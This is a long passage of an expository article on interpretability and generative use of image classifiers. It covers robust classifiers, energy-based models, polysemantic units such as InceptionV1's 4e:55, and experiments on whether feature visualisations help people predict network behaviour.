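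Such a blur can already contain a dark shape in the middle, grass below and sky above. At a distance of 40, each pixel value can typically change by only about a tenth of the brightness range, so much of the broad colour layout has to come from the starting image. This is a milder version of the problem with Nguyen and colleagues' averages of 15 photographs. The search can also start from a hand-drawn sketch of an animal, in which case the finished picture keeps the sketch's main characteristics.

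Santurkar and colleagues printed randomly chosen results, which is better evidence than a selection of the best, and called them diverse and realistic. The scores were mixed:

| | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception score, ImageNet (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| FID, ImageNet (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 | not reported |
| Inception score, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9.2 | 11.2 |

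The researchers explain the first two rows by noting that their pictures are themselves adversarial examples. An image optimised to get a confident label from one classifier often gets the same confident label from another, and confident labels raise the Inception score. FID is the more credible measure here, and the pictures scored far worse on it than BigGAN's.

They describe faults in related tasks but don't count how many of the drawn animals had the right number of heads or legs. When the search filled in a missing part of a photograph, some results were plausible but different from the original, and others were plainly wrong. When it enlarged small pictures, the results looked blocky, because the starting image was a crude enlargement.

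The most revealing fault occurred when a classifier trained only on zebras and horses was used to turn zebras into horses. One version, trained against a different kind of small change, had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, and the conversion went wrong. No small change to an image can erase a blue sky, so adversarial training does not push a classifier to stop relying on it. The same would be true of the arms in Google's dumbbell pictures.

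### The cost in accuracy

Robust classifiers make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. Engstrom and colleagues measured an accuracy on ImageNet of 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet50 and 57.9% for a robust one. On the nine broad categories, the figures were 98.0% and 92.4%. But the robust network classified 35.2% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary one, though it still got most of them wrong.

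Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already proved that such a trade-off exists in one simple setting. They attribute it to robust classifiers learning fundamentally different features than standard ones. Fragile cues can be good evidence about unaltered photographs, so a network that stops using them has less information for classifying those photographs.

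The classifier used to generate the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, yet its pictures are more recognisable than those from a classifier that labels three quarters of photographs correctly. Some of this loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *MAGIC* uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained to withstand smaller changes to images, which remains highly accurate and can still guide image generation. But the method also uses a generative adversarial network to narrow the search, so the results don't depend on the classifier alone.

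### Training the free quantity in the logits

Adversarial training never asks which images are common. The Joint Energy-based Model, or JEM, does. Grathwohl and colleagues keep the classifier's design and give its logits a second meaning:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{e^{S(x)}}{Z},\qquad S(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z$, which is why such a density is called unnormalised. But it cancels when $p(x,y)$ is divided by $p(x)$, leaving the usual softmax. For logits of 9, 7 and 1, $S$ is about 9.13. Adding 100 to each logit doesn't change the label probabilities, but it now makes the image $e^{100}$ times as probable.

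Training maximises $\log p(y|x)+\log p(x)$. The first term is the usual one, and the second has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(x)=\nabla_\theta S(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla_\theta S(x')\right]$$

where $x'$ is an image drawn from the model's own distribution. Each update therefore raises $S$ on real photographs and lowers it on images that the model currently considers probable.

To find those images, the program usually takes one from a store of 10,000 earlier samples, and one time in twenty it starts from random noise. It then makes 20 steps of the form

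$$x'\leftarrow x'+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x'}+0.01\,n$$

where $n$ is random noise with a spread of 1. Apart from the noise, this is activation maximisation aimed at $S$. If the search finds a grid of loose dumbbell ends with a high score, the next update lowers the score of that grid. A picture that fools the network becomes a training example, which never happens to an ordinary classifier.

In theory, a sampler with steps this large should add noise with a spread of about 1.4, which would swamp an image whose values run from −1 to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues use much less noise. They accept that this makes the sampler invalid, but say the approximation works in practice.

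The main tests of JEM used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. JEM's accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. Most of that gap came from leaving out a component called batch normalisation, since the ordinary network got 93.6% without it. JEM's FID (lower is better) was 38.4, while two dedicated generators of the time scored about 25.

One experiment compared three kinds of training by starting from noise and searching for an image that the network gave a probability above 90% of being a car. The ordinary classifier produced unstructured noise. The adversarially trained classifier produced images with some structure, but they still looked unrealistic. JEM produced images with recognisable attributes of cars. Santurkar and colleagues got better pictures from an adversarially trained classifier by starting from blurred photographs, which also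 suggests that the starting image matters.

JEM's training was unstable. Occasionally the store supplied a sample with a very low $S$, whose gradient was many times larger than the others and ruined the network. The researchers often had to go back to a saved copy and continue with different random numbers, lower the learning rate, or double the number of sampling steps. New samples, which had been through few steps, nearly always looked like frogs, while old ones nearly always looked like cars. A sample's content therefore encoded its age, which has nothing to do with how common frogs and cars are.

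According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), much of the later work on JEM made it more stable and less computationally demanding but kept the sampling loop. Researchers are still looking for other samplers because of the instability, as *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) explains.

### Combining the two kinds of training

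In *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues combine JEM with adversarial training in a method called EB-JDAT. They look for the small change to a photograph that most reduces its probability under the model, then train the network to narrow the gap between the altered photograph and the original. This training acts on the images' scores as well as their labels. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Rows three to five add the parts of the method one at a time, and the last row uses a newer variant of JEM as the base.

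| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| Strongest earlier JEM | 96.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training on labels only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| With the gap-narrowing term | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
| With JEM's sampling loop as well | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |
| EB-JDAT on the newer base | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |

The pictures improve most between the third and fourth rows, where training begins to act on the scores of images. JEM's sampling loop then adds little. However, the comparison puts ordinary adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the sampler follows the model's estimate of $p(x)$, which training on labels does not directly control. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this problem by following the probability of a label.

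The choice of starting image affected these scores as much as the training did. Jiang and colleagues report that WEAT, an earlier robust classifier, had an FID of 30.7 with one way of choosing starting images and 177.9 with another. The FID of a robust classifier's pictures is therefore weak evidence about the classifier unless the starting images are known. The strongest earlier JEM also produced better pictures than EB-JDAT, so robustness did not account for the best pictures in this comparison.

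EB-JDAT reached 63.0% accuracy in its largest test, which used 100 ImageNet categories at 64 by 64 pixels. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop JEM's sampler. They first train a robust classifier in the usual way, then add a second loss that trains the network to give real photographs a high $S$ and counterfeits a low one. They make the counterfeits with the same kind of search that adversarial training uses.

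This resembles adding a category of pure static, which would let a perfect classifier determine $p(x)$. Here, though, the fake images improve as the network does, so crude checks are soon not enough to detect them.

A later version of the work, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, reports 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet pictures that match those of VAR-d16, a dedicated generator, and surpass those of two older diffusion models. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives an FID of 3.29. The paper describes its method as the first energy-based hybrid to work at such resolutions, but *EGC* (2023) had already reported using a single energy-based network for both classification and generation on ImageNet at that size. By these figures, the gap between hybrids and dedicated generators has narrowed a great deal, although *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still describes JEM's pictures as worse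 than those of dedicated generators.

### Classifying with an image generator

The opposite approach starts with a model that can generate images and uses it to classify them. By Bayes' rule, if all labels are equally common, the most probable label for an image is the one under which the image is most probable. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) applied this to the text-to-image models Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti.

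Parti builds an image piece by piece and can compute the probability of an image given a caption directly. The other two are diffusion models, which need an indirect method. The program adds noise to the image and has the model remove it once for each label, with the caption "A bad photo of a dumbbell", then "A bad photo of a barbell", and so on. It chooses the label whose caption gives the closest reconstruction:

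$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\|x-\tilde x(x_t,y,t)\|^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise of strength $t$, $\tilde x$ is the reconstruction, and $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. If the average errors were 0.020 for dumbbell, 0.023 for barbell and 0.031 for banana, the answer would be dumbbell. An error that all the captions share, perhaps from a complicated background, doesn't change which caption has the smallest error. So even a model that can draw the background doesn't use that ability to choose a label.

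Jaini and colleagues compared these classifiers with 52 discriminative models, as well as CLIP and ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. The 17 sets of test images included sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues' mixtures of shape and texture. Ninety people had given 85,120 answers to the same images. In the table, "shape answers" is the measure Geirhos and colleagues used. Error agreement measures whether a model and people make mistakes on the same images, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

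| Model | Shape answers | Accuracy | Error agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet50 trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |

People gave shape answers 96% of the time on average. Imagen and Stable Diffusion were almost as accurate as people without being trained to classify, though ViT-22B was more accurate than either.

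The high share of shape answers may come from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective. In the last row, training ResNet50 with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models raised its share from 21% to 57%. Adding the noise to the test images as well raised it to 78%, although accuracy then fell to 43%. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, so a model that learns from noisy images has to rely more on shape, whatever its objective. The text-to-image models also learned from captions and from different images, which may have contributed. Both Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues later criticised the measure itself.

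All three models were much worse than people at recognising rotated images, and they also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog on request. The same gap in the models' knowledge probably explains both failures, although an ordinary classifier can recognise things it can't draw.

Later work questions how closely classification and generation are tied. *Joint Flow Matching* argues that reusing a generator in this way is a useful trick but doesn't make the two consistent with each other. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also treats JEMs as generative classifiers, and according to its title, the models that match people most closely fall somewhere between the generative and discriminative extremes.

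The text-to-image models differ from ResNet50 in too many ways to isolate the effect of the objective, but Engstrom and colleagues' two ResNet50s do isolate it, at least for inversion. The two networks had the same design and were trained on the same labelled photographs, and changing the loss changed whether a search without an image prior produced a recognisable image. Incoherent pictures from an ordinary classifier are therefore poor evidence about classifiers in general. But the alternative loss still rewards only correct labels and does not require an ostrich to have one head. The strongest results at drawing whole objects come from objectives that also penalise the network for scoring images it generated as highly as photographs, so these networks learn from more than the labels.

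## What do a network's internal units show about the categories it distinguishes?

An optimised picture of a dumbbell shows the combined effect of all the units that contribute to the dumbbell logit. In InceptionV1, the last layer before the logits has 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over all positions and computes the logit of category $k$ as

$$z_k=b_k+\sum_{i=1}^{1024}w_{ki}\,a_i$$

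where $a_i$ is the average activation of channel $i$, $w_{ki}$ is the weight that connects it to the category, and $b_k$ is a constant. The arms in Google's dumbbell pictures could have come from one channel with a large weight or from dozens with small ones, and the pictures alone can't settle which. To find out, researchers study the channels separately. (They usually call a whole channel a unit or a neuron, because one filter produces all of its values.)

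### Matching units with labels

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced Network Dissection, a way of naming units automatically. It needs a collection of photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The program runs the photographs through the network and finds, for each unit, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the photograph and marks the area above the threshold. The score for unit $k$ and label $c$ measures how well the marked areas coincide with the labelled ones:

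$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the area the unit marks in photograph $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area people labelled. The numerator is the number of pixels in both areas, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is low partly because an enlarged activation map is too coarse to follow an object's outline.

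Suppose a unit marks 2,000 pixels, half of them on cats' faces and half on car fronts. If people have labelled 3,000 pixels as cats' faces and 4,000 as car fronts, the unit scores 1,000/4,000, or 0.25, for cats' faces and 1,000/5,000, or 0.20, for car fronts. The unit would be listed as a cat-face detector in a table that gives only the best label for each unit, although half of its strongest responses are to cars.

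Bau and colleagues found that units matching colours and textures dominated the early layers of classifiers, while units matching objects and parts became more common in later layers. This agrees with the hierarchy Zeiler and Fergus saw in their projections. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists Network Dissection among the early studies that found that units align closely with recognisable concepts.

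Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match labels more often than random mixtures of units do. They rotated the representation, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, so a classifier could work equally well from the mixtures, but far fewer of them matched labels than the original units did. Individual units therefore have some special connection with the things people name.

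A unit can match a label without the network using that unit to choose its answer. Bau and colleagues later tested whether a scene classifier uses such units by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the small group that mattered most for one kind of scene sharply reduced the network's accuracy on that scene but hardly changed its accuracy over all scenes. This is much better evidence than overlap with a label that those units support the category. But a unit can support "ski resort" by responding to snow, so its importance for a category doesn't make it a detector of that category.

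### Woks, frying pans and noodles

Studying units separately misses their combinations, which the network uses to compute its logits. Activation atlases, which researchers at OpenAI and Google introduced in 2019, show the combinations that occur in practice. To make an atlas, a program collects the activations of a whole layer at positions in many photographs, arranges them so that similar ones are close together, and averages each neighbourhood. It then draws a picture for each average with the kind of search used to visualise single units. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports using hundreds of thousands of examples.

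An atlas can also show what separates two categories. A metal rim that adds 3 to both the wok and frying-pan logits doesn't change the odds between them, because those odds depend only on the difference between the logits. If noodles add 2 to the wok logit and 0.5 to the frying-pan logit, they multiply the odds in favour of "wok" by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Such an atlas can therefore make noodles more prominent than metal, even though every wok has metal and many contain no noodles.

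In the real atlas, frying pans looked squarer, while woks looked rounder and deeper. Noodles also counted as evidence for a wok. The researchers then added noodles to the corner of images, which fooled the network 45% of the time, according to OpenAI. The atlas had led them to this weakness without a pixel-by-pixel search. The 45% figure would be more informative alongside the success rate of a similar patch of rice or grass, because covering part of a photograph can change the network's answer whatever the patch shows.

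Other changes that people designed the same way succeeded up to 93% of the time, because they contained far more of what certain feature detectors respond to than a normal photograph does.

Noodles evidently appeared with woks more often than with frying pans in the training photographs, although they aren't part of what makes a pan a wok. The water in the boat pictures from *Probing the Probes* is a similar case. A picture of what separates two categories can therefore accurately show how the network distinguishes them while misleading the reader about what a wok is.

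### A unit for cats and cars

Looking at units one at a time would be most useful if each responded to a single thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal ImageNet classifier in which each unit fires only for a specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Some units in InceptionV1 come close. *Curve Detectors* reports that a family of units responds to curves at different orientations and has no meaningful secondary function. The researchers looked at images that activated these units weakly as well as strongly, and found that the weak responses were to things like edges and angles, which partly resemble curves.

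Unit 55 in a later layer, 4e, seemed much less orderly. It responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses this unit, known as 4e:55, as an example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. Yosinski and colleagues' channel for dogs' faces and flowers was an earlier example, but 4e:55 became the standard one.

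A picture optimised for a unit that responds to both cats and cars may show cats, cars or a mixture, and none of these reliably shows what the unit contributes to a category. If the unit really has two unrelated functions, researchers would have to separate them before they could use it to explain how the network recognises a cat.

*Zoom In* found that many units look mysterious at first but usually have a simple explanation. It treated polysemantic units as an exception and acknowledged that they might mean the rest of the essay was too optimistic.

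### Packing three features into two units

The leading explanation for such units was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two units has two dimensions, so if each unit had to stand for one feature, the layer could represent only two. It can represent three by giving each a direction, with an angle of 120 degrees between any two of them:

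$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is present, the two units have the values 1 and 0. A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying these values by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and rectification turns the negative values into zeros. The later layer therefore recovers the first feature exactly, even though the first unit's value depends on all three features. If the first two features are both present, the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the later layer detects both at half strength.

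Using one unit for several features works well if the features rarely occur together. Suppose three features are each present in 1% of images, independently of the others. About 3% of images then contain at least one, but only about 0.03% contain two or more. Cats and the fronts of cars rarely appear together in an ImageNet photograph, so a network could save space by using one unit for both.

Researchers could fully understand how superposition made units polysemantic in Elhage and colleagues' small artificial networks. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that finding a polysemantic unit in a real network doesn't show that superposition is the cause. For example, if two units represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each unit responds to both features. Yet there is no superposition, because there are as many units as features and the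 directions are at right angles. A later layer can recover each feature without interference, and a rotation of 45 degrees would give each unit a single meaning.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that polysemantic units arise even in networks with spare capacity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways a unit can have several meanings without superposition, including that a feature may not correspond to a direction. So the superposition hypothesis explains how a network *could* benefit from combining cats and cars in one unit, but finding such a unit is not enough to confirm the hypothesis.

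### Taking mixed units apart

If a layer represents features as directions, one can look for the directions instead of studying the units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. It rebuilds the layer's activations $a$ from a larger set of directions $d_j$, while using only a few of them for any one image:

$$\min\;\Big\|a-\sum_j f_jd_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j,\qquad f_j\ge0$$

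The number $f_j$ is the strength of direction $j$, and the second term penalizes using many directions at once. A successful sparse autoencoder would find the three original directions from the activations of the two-unit layer above, even though it would receive only two numbers per image.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors for orientations that had seemed to be missing when researchers looked only at individual units. They also split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings. However, 4e:55 is in a much later layer than those the study covered.

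Splitting a unit also doesn't establish that it responded to unrelated patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition. They receive the whole layer's activations, so a unit that detects one pattern in both cats and cars could still appear to split, because fur and metal activate different units elsewhere in the layer. The autoencoder might then find a "cat" direction and a "car" direction that both include this unit, and each would look purer than the unit does.

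Other methods separate a unit's inputs instead. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hesse and colleagues replaced a polysemantic channel in a convolutional network with several channels that each respond to one concept. This was possible because the original channel's different responses came from different patterns of activity in the layer below. A related method, PURE, traces these routes without changing the network's weights, and its separated units give clearer pictures. Here too, separate routes may share a meaning. For example, a network might detect a pointed outline from whiskers and ears in one photograph and from a bonnet and headlights in another, then treat both the same way.

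### The case for a V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata gave up the earlier reading of 4e:55 on 15 October 2026. He had co-written *Zoom In* and helped propose superposition as an explanation. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, and he describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

Cammarata had seen the images that activate unit 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what single feature they might share. He concluded that the unit detects a V shape, which appears in a cat's face and the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that foxes' faces and V-shaped flames activate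 it too, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

The flames and pool tables are the most persuasive of these examples, because a unit for cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to either. The snail's shell is less informative, since neither reading predicts a response to it. A better negative example would be a cat or a car photographed from an angle that hides the V, which should activate the unit under the older reading but not under the new one. One could also compare the unit's response to cats with its response to plain Vs drawn on a blank background. If the drawings had little effect, the V might be only part of what the unit detects.

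Cammarata says that InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred units of this kind, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. This claim matters much more than the one about 4e:55, because a single misread unit could be an accident. If he is right, researchers who tried to describe these units by listing objects were using the wrong terms.

Cammarata also rejects the main circuit used to support the superposition hypothesis. *Zoom In* had shown a unit for cars whose output appeared to spread into a group of dog units in the next layer. The researchers thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog units, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says no later unit recovers the car from that combination. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one with the right structure. If nothing recovers the car, the most important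 part of the earlier account is missing, because packing features together saves space only if the network can still use them.

Cammarata's remaining evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in its last layer had been easy to interpret, which he attributes to an architecture that made the late layers learn badly and poor visualisation tools that made them look even worse. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer are easy to interpret.

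If the judgements hold up, this shows that classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require units that are hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, which has different weights and, by his account, worse late layers. For that network, he relies partly on retraining the original architecture and watching the least clear units develop. These units seemed to expand from one pattern into neighbouring ones. He calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the units that looked polysemantic.

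Comparing networks of different sizes gives more direct evidence about superposition, which should lead smaller networks to combine more unrelated things in each unit. Cammarata trained versions of a network that differed in size by a factor of 300 and says this didn't happen. Units in the smaller networks covered broader groups, such as many kinds of car, and units in the larger ones were more specific.

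Another way to test the two explanations is to retrain the same network from different random weights. Under superposition, which features share a unit is close to arbitrary, so one run might pair cats with cars and another might pair cats with aeroplanes. If cats and cars share a unit because both contain a V, the pairing should recur across runs.

### How broad can one meaning be?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

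This objection is hard to dismiss, because recursive generalization can connect quite different things. In one of Cammarata's examples, a unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have little in common. One could describe the result either as a single unit that has generalized or as a polysemantic unit with a known history.

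In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's response) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He acknowledges that these shares depend on the definition of "one thing" and on how far one looks into weak activations. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Because the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

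There is also a risk of finding a common theme after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and suggests that they are linked by being produced in Italy. With enough patience, one can find a link between almost any handful of objects, so even an appealing explanation like this one would have to predict responses to new examples to be convincing. If it is right, the unit should respond to Vespa scooters but not to a red sports car known to come from Germany.

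Goodfire's companion paper uses prediction as one of its main tests. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, wrote descriptions of units in another Qwen language model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text rarely contains anything close to the description. The equivalent for 4e:55 would be to distinguish V shapes from random photographs. It would be harder and more useful to distinguish them from cats and cars without a V.

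The companion paper also makes a weaker claim than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues say that some units are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a unit counts as polysemantic "can depend on choices about what constitutes a single concept". They study language models, which differ from image classifiers in design, training and size, and they don't test InceptionV1, so their results can't establish what 4e:55 does.

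Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This applies to the V-shape reading even if every example so far supports it, because the unit could contribute something different when it fires weakly or together with units that nobody has examined.

Two inputs that seem unrelated may have the same effect on later layers, so looking at a unit's output as well as its inputs would make its role less uncertain. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in a language model that contributes to the answer "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The unit looks like an arbitrary mixture in a list of its inputs, but the connection is clear from its output. In the cases the paper sampled,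 units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

### Recognising a cat without a cat unit

A V-shape unit would be useful to a classifier even though it can't tell a cat from a car by itself. Suppose three units have the value 1 or 0 depending on whether a photograph contains a V shape ($v$), fur ($f$) or metal ($m$). Two units in the next layer compute

$$\text{cat}=\max(0,\,v+f-1),\qquad \text{car}=\max(0,\,v+m-1)$$

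A cat's face has a V and fur, so the small network outputs 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The front of a car has a V and metal, so the network outputs 0 for "cat" and 1 for "car". A V-shaped flame or a round furry face activates neither output. The network always distinguishes cats from cars, although one of its units responds to both.

Shared units of this kind can also let a network use fewer units without superposition. Ten units for shapes and ten for surfaces can represent a hundred combinations, which would otherwise require a hundred separate units. Each unit still has a single meaning, but that meaning needn't be the name of an object.

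Network Dissection can miss such a meaning because it scores units only against labels people supplied. If the collection had labels for cats' faces and car fronts but none for V shapes, 4e:55 could receive one of the object labels or none. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying he used to think of units as "human-shaped nouns" and now thinks more about what each one lets through to later layers.

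An optimised picture of 4e:55 that combined a cat's ears with headlights would therefore show only that several things raise the activation of one unit, not that InceptionV1 confuses cats with cars or treats headlights as part of a cat. To learn how the network recognises a cat, researchers would also have to find the units that distinguish fur from metal and see how later layers combine their outputs.

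## Can people predict a network's behaviour from these pictures?

A picture that shows what a unit responds to should help people predict which new photographs will activate the unit. Researchers can test whether it does, as Tigges and colleagues tested their written descriptions. If seeing the picture doesn't improve people's predictions, they have learned little about the unit from it, however meaningful it looks.

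### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such test on units in the middle layers of a network (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). They used InceptionV1 and treated each channel, averaged over all positions, as one unit.

In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine example images that strongly activated a single unit, and the other side showed nine that activated it very weakly. Between them were two new photographs. Out of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, one ranked about hundredth for how strongly it activated the unit, and the other ranked in the bottom 20. The participant clicked on the photograph they thought activated the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the right answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

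Some trials used synthetic pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization* as examples, others used photographs from the two ends of the same ranking, and a third set had no examples. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. The researchers had picked nine of the units because they looked easy to interpret and the other 36 at random.

With no examples, the participants scored close to chance. With synthetic pictures they were right 82% of the time, give or take 4 points, and with photographs 92%, give or take 2. The synthetic pictures therefore helped, but people made less than half as many mistakes with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Scores were only slightly higher for the hand-picked units than for the random ones.

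A second experiment used 80 units and 23 people, 13 of whom had no expertise. The experts did no better than the others. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the first experiment online, with nine of the original units and 130 people for each kind of example (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*).

| Participants | Examples shown | Correct with synthetic pictures | Correct with photographs |
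|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in the laboratory | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| 23 in the laboratory | One strong | about 65% | 73% |
| 23 in the laboratory | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| 260 online | Nine strong, nine weak | 65% | 84% |

Photographs helped people predict the network's behaviour better than synthetic pictures did every time. The 82% for synthetic pictures looks high, since the same arrangement of examples gave 72% and 65% in the later experiments.

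The averages hide large differences between units. For one unit, only four of the ten experts answered correctly with synthetic pictures, but nine did with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that the participant could say what the unit detects.

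The researchers made the task as easy as they could to find an upper limit on how helpful the pictures are. A few participants said they sometimes just ruled out the photograph that resembled the weak examples. That strategy works when the two photographs come from opposite extremes, but it would help much less if both activated the unit moderately.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as examples, because the images to be judged are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but the task doesn't measure the main advantage claimed for synthetic pictures. *Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs might not separate the two. A unit that responds to dogs' eyes and a unit that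 responds to whole dogs' faces might have nearly the same top photographs, because photographs that show a dog's eyes usually show its face.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed their main experiment to test that claim. If people know what causes a unit's response, they should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change it. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square with sides 40% as long as the photograph's. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would again be right half the time.

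The test covered 18 randomly chosen units of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, took part. The first group saw nine synthetic pictures for each unit, the second saw nine photographs, and the third saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures. The fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no examples.

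People without examples were right 60% of the time, probably because they could guess that covering the main object would matter more than covering the background. Synthetic pictures raised this to 67%, give or take 4 points, and the three other kinds of example gave between 66% and 67%. The results for the four kinds did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so participants' carelessness can't explain much of the result.

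The 7-point gain is less than a fifth of the gap between 60% and a perfect score. A simple rule, always choosing the copy whose hidden area varied least in colour, scored 63% without any information about the unit. Synthetic pictures helped a little, but the experiment showed no sign of the special advantage in identifying causes.

The size of the square limits what we can conclude from this result. A square that large may cover both a dog's eye and much of its face, so even someone who knew which of the two the unit detected might predict no better. People also tended to be more accurate when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that some questions were hard whatever examples people had seen. A fairer test of the eye-and-face case would cover only the eyes in one copy and an equal area of the face in the other.

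### Nine networks from different years

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and the superposition hypothesis suggests that larger, later networks should be easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people and collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. About 30 people judged each unit with each kind of example.

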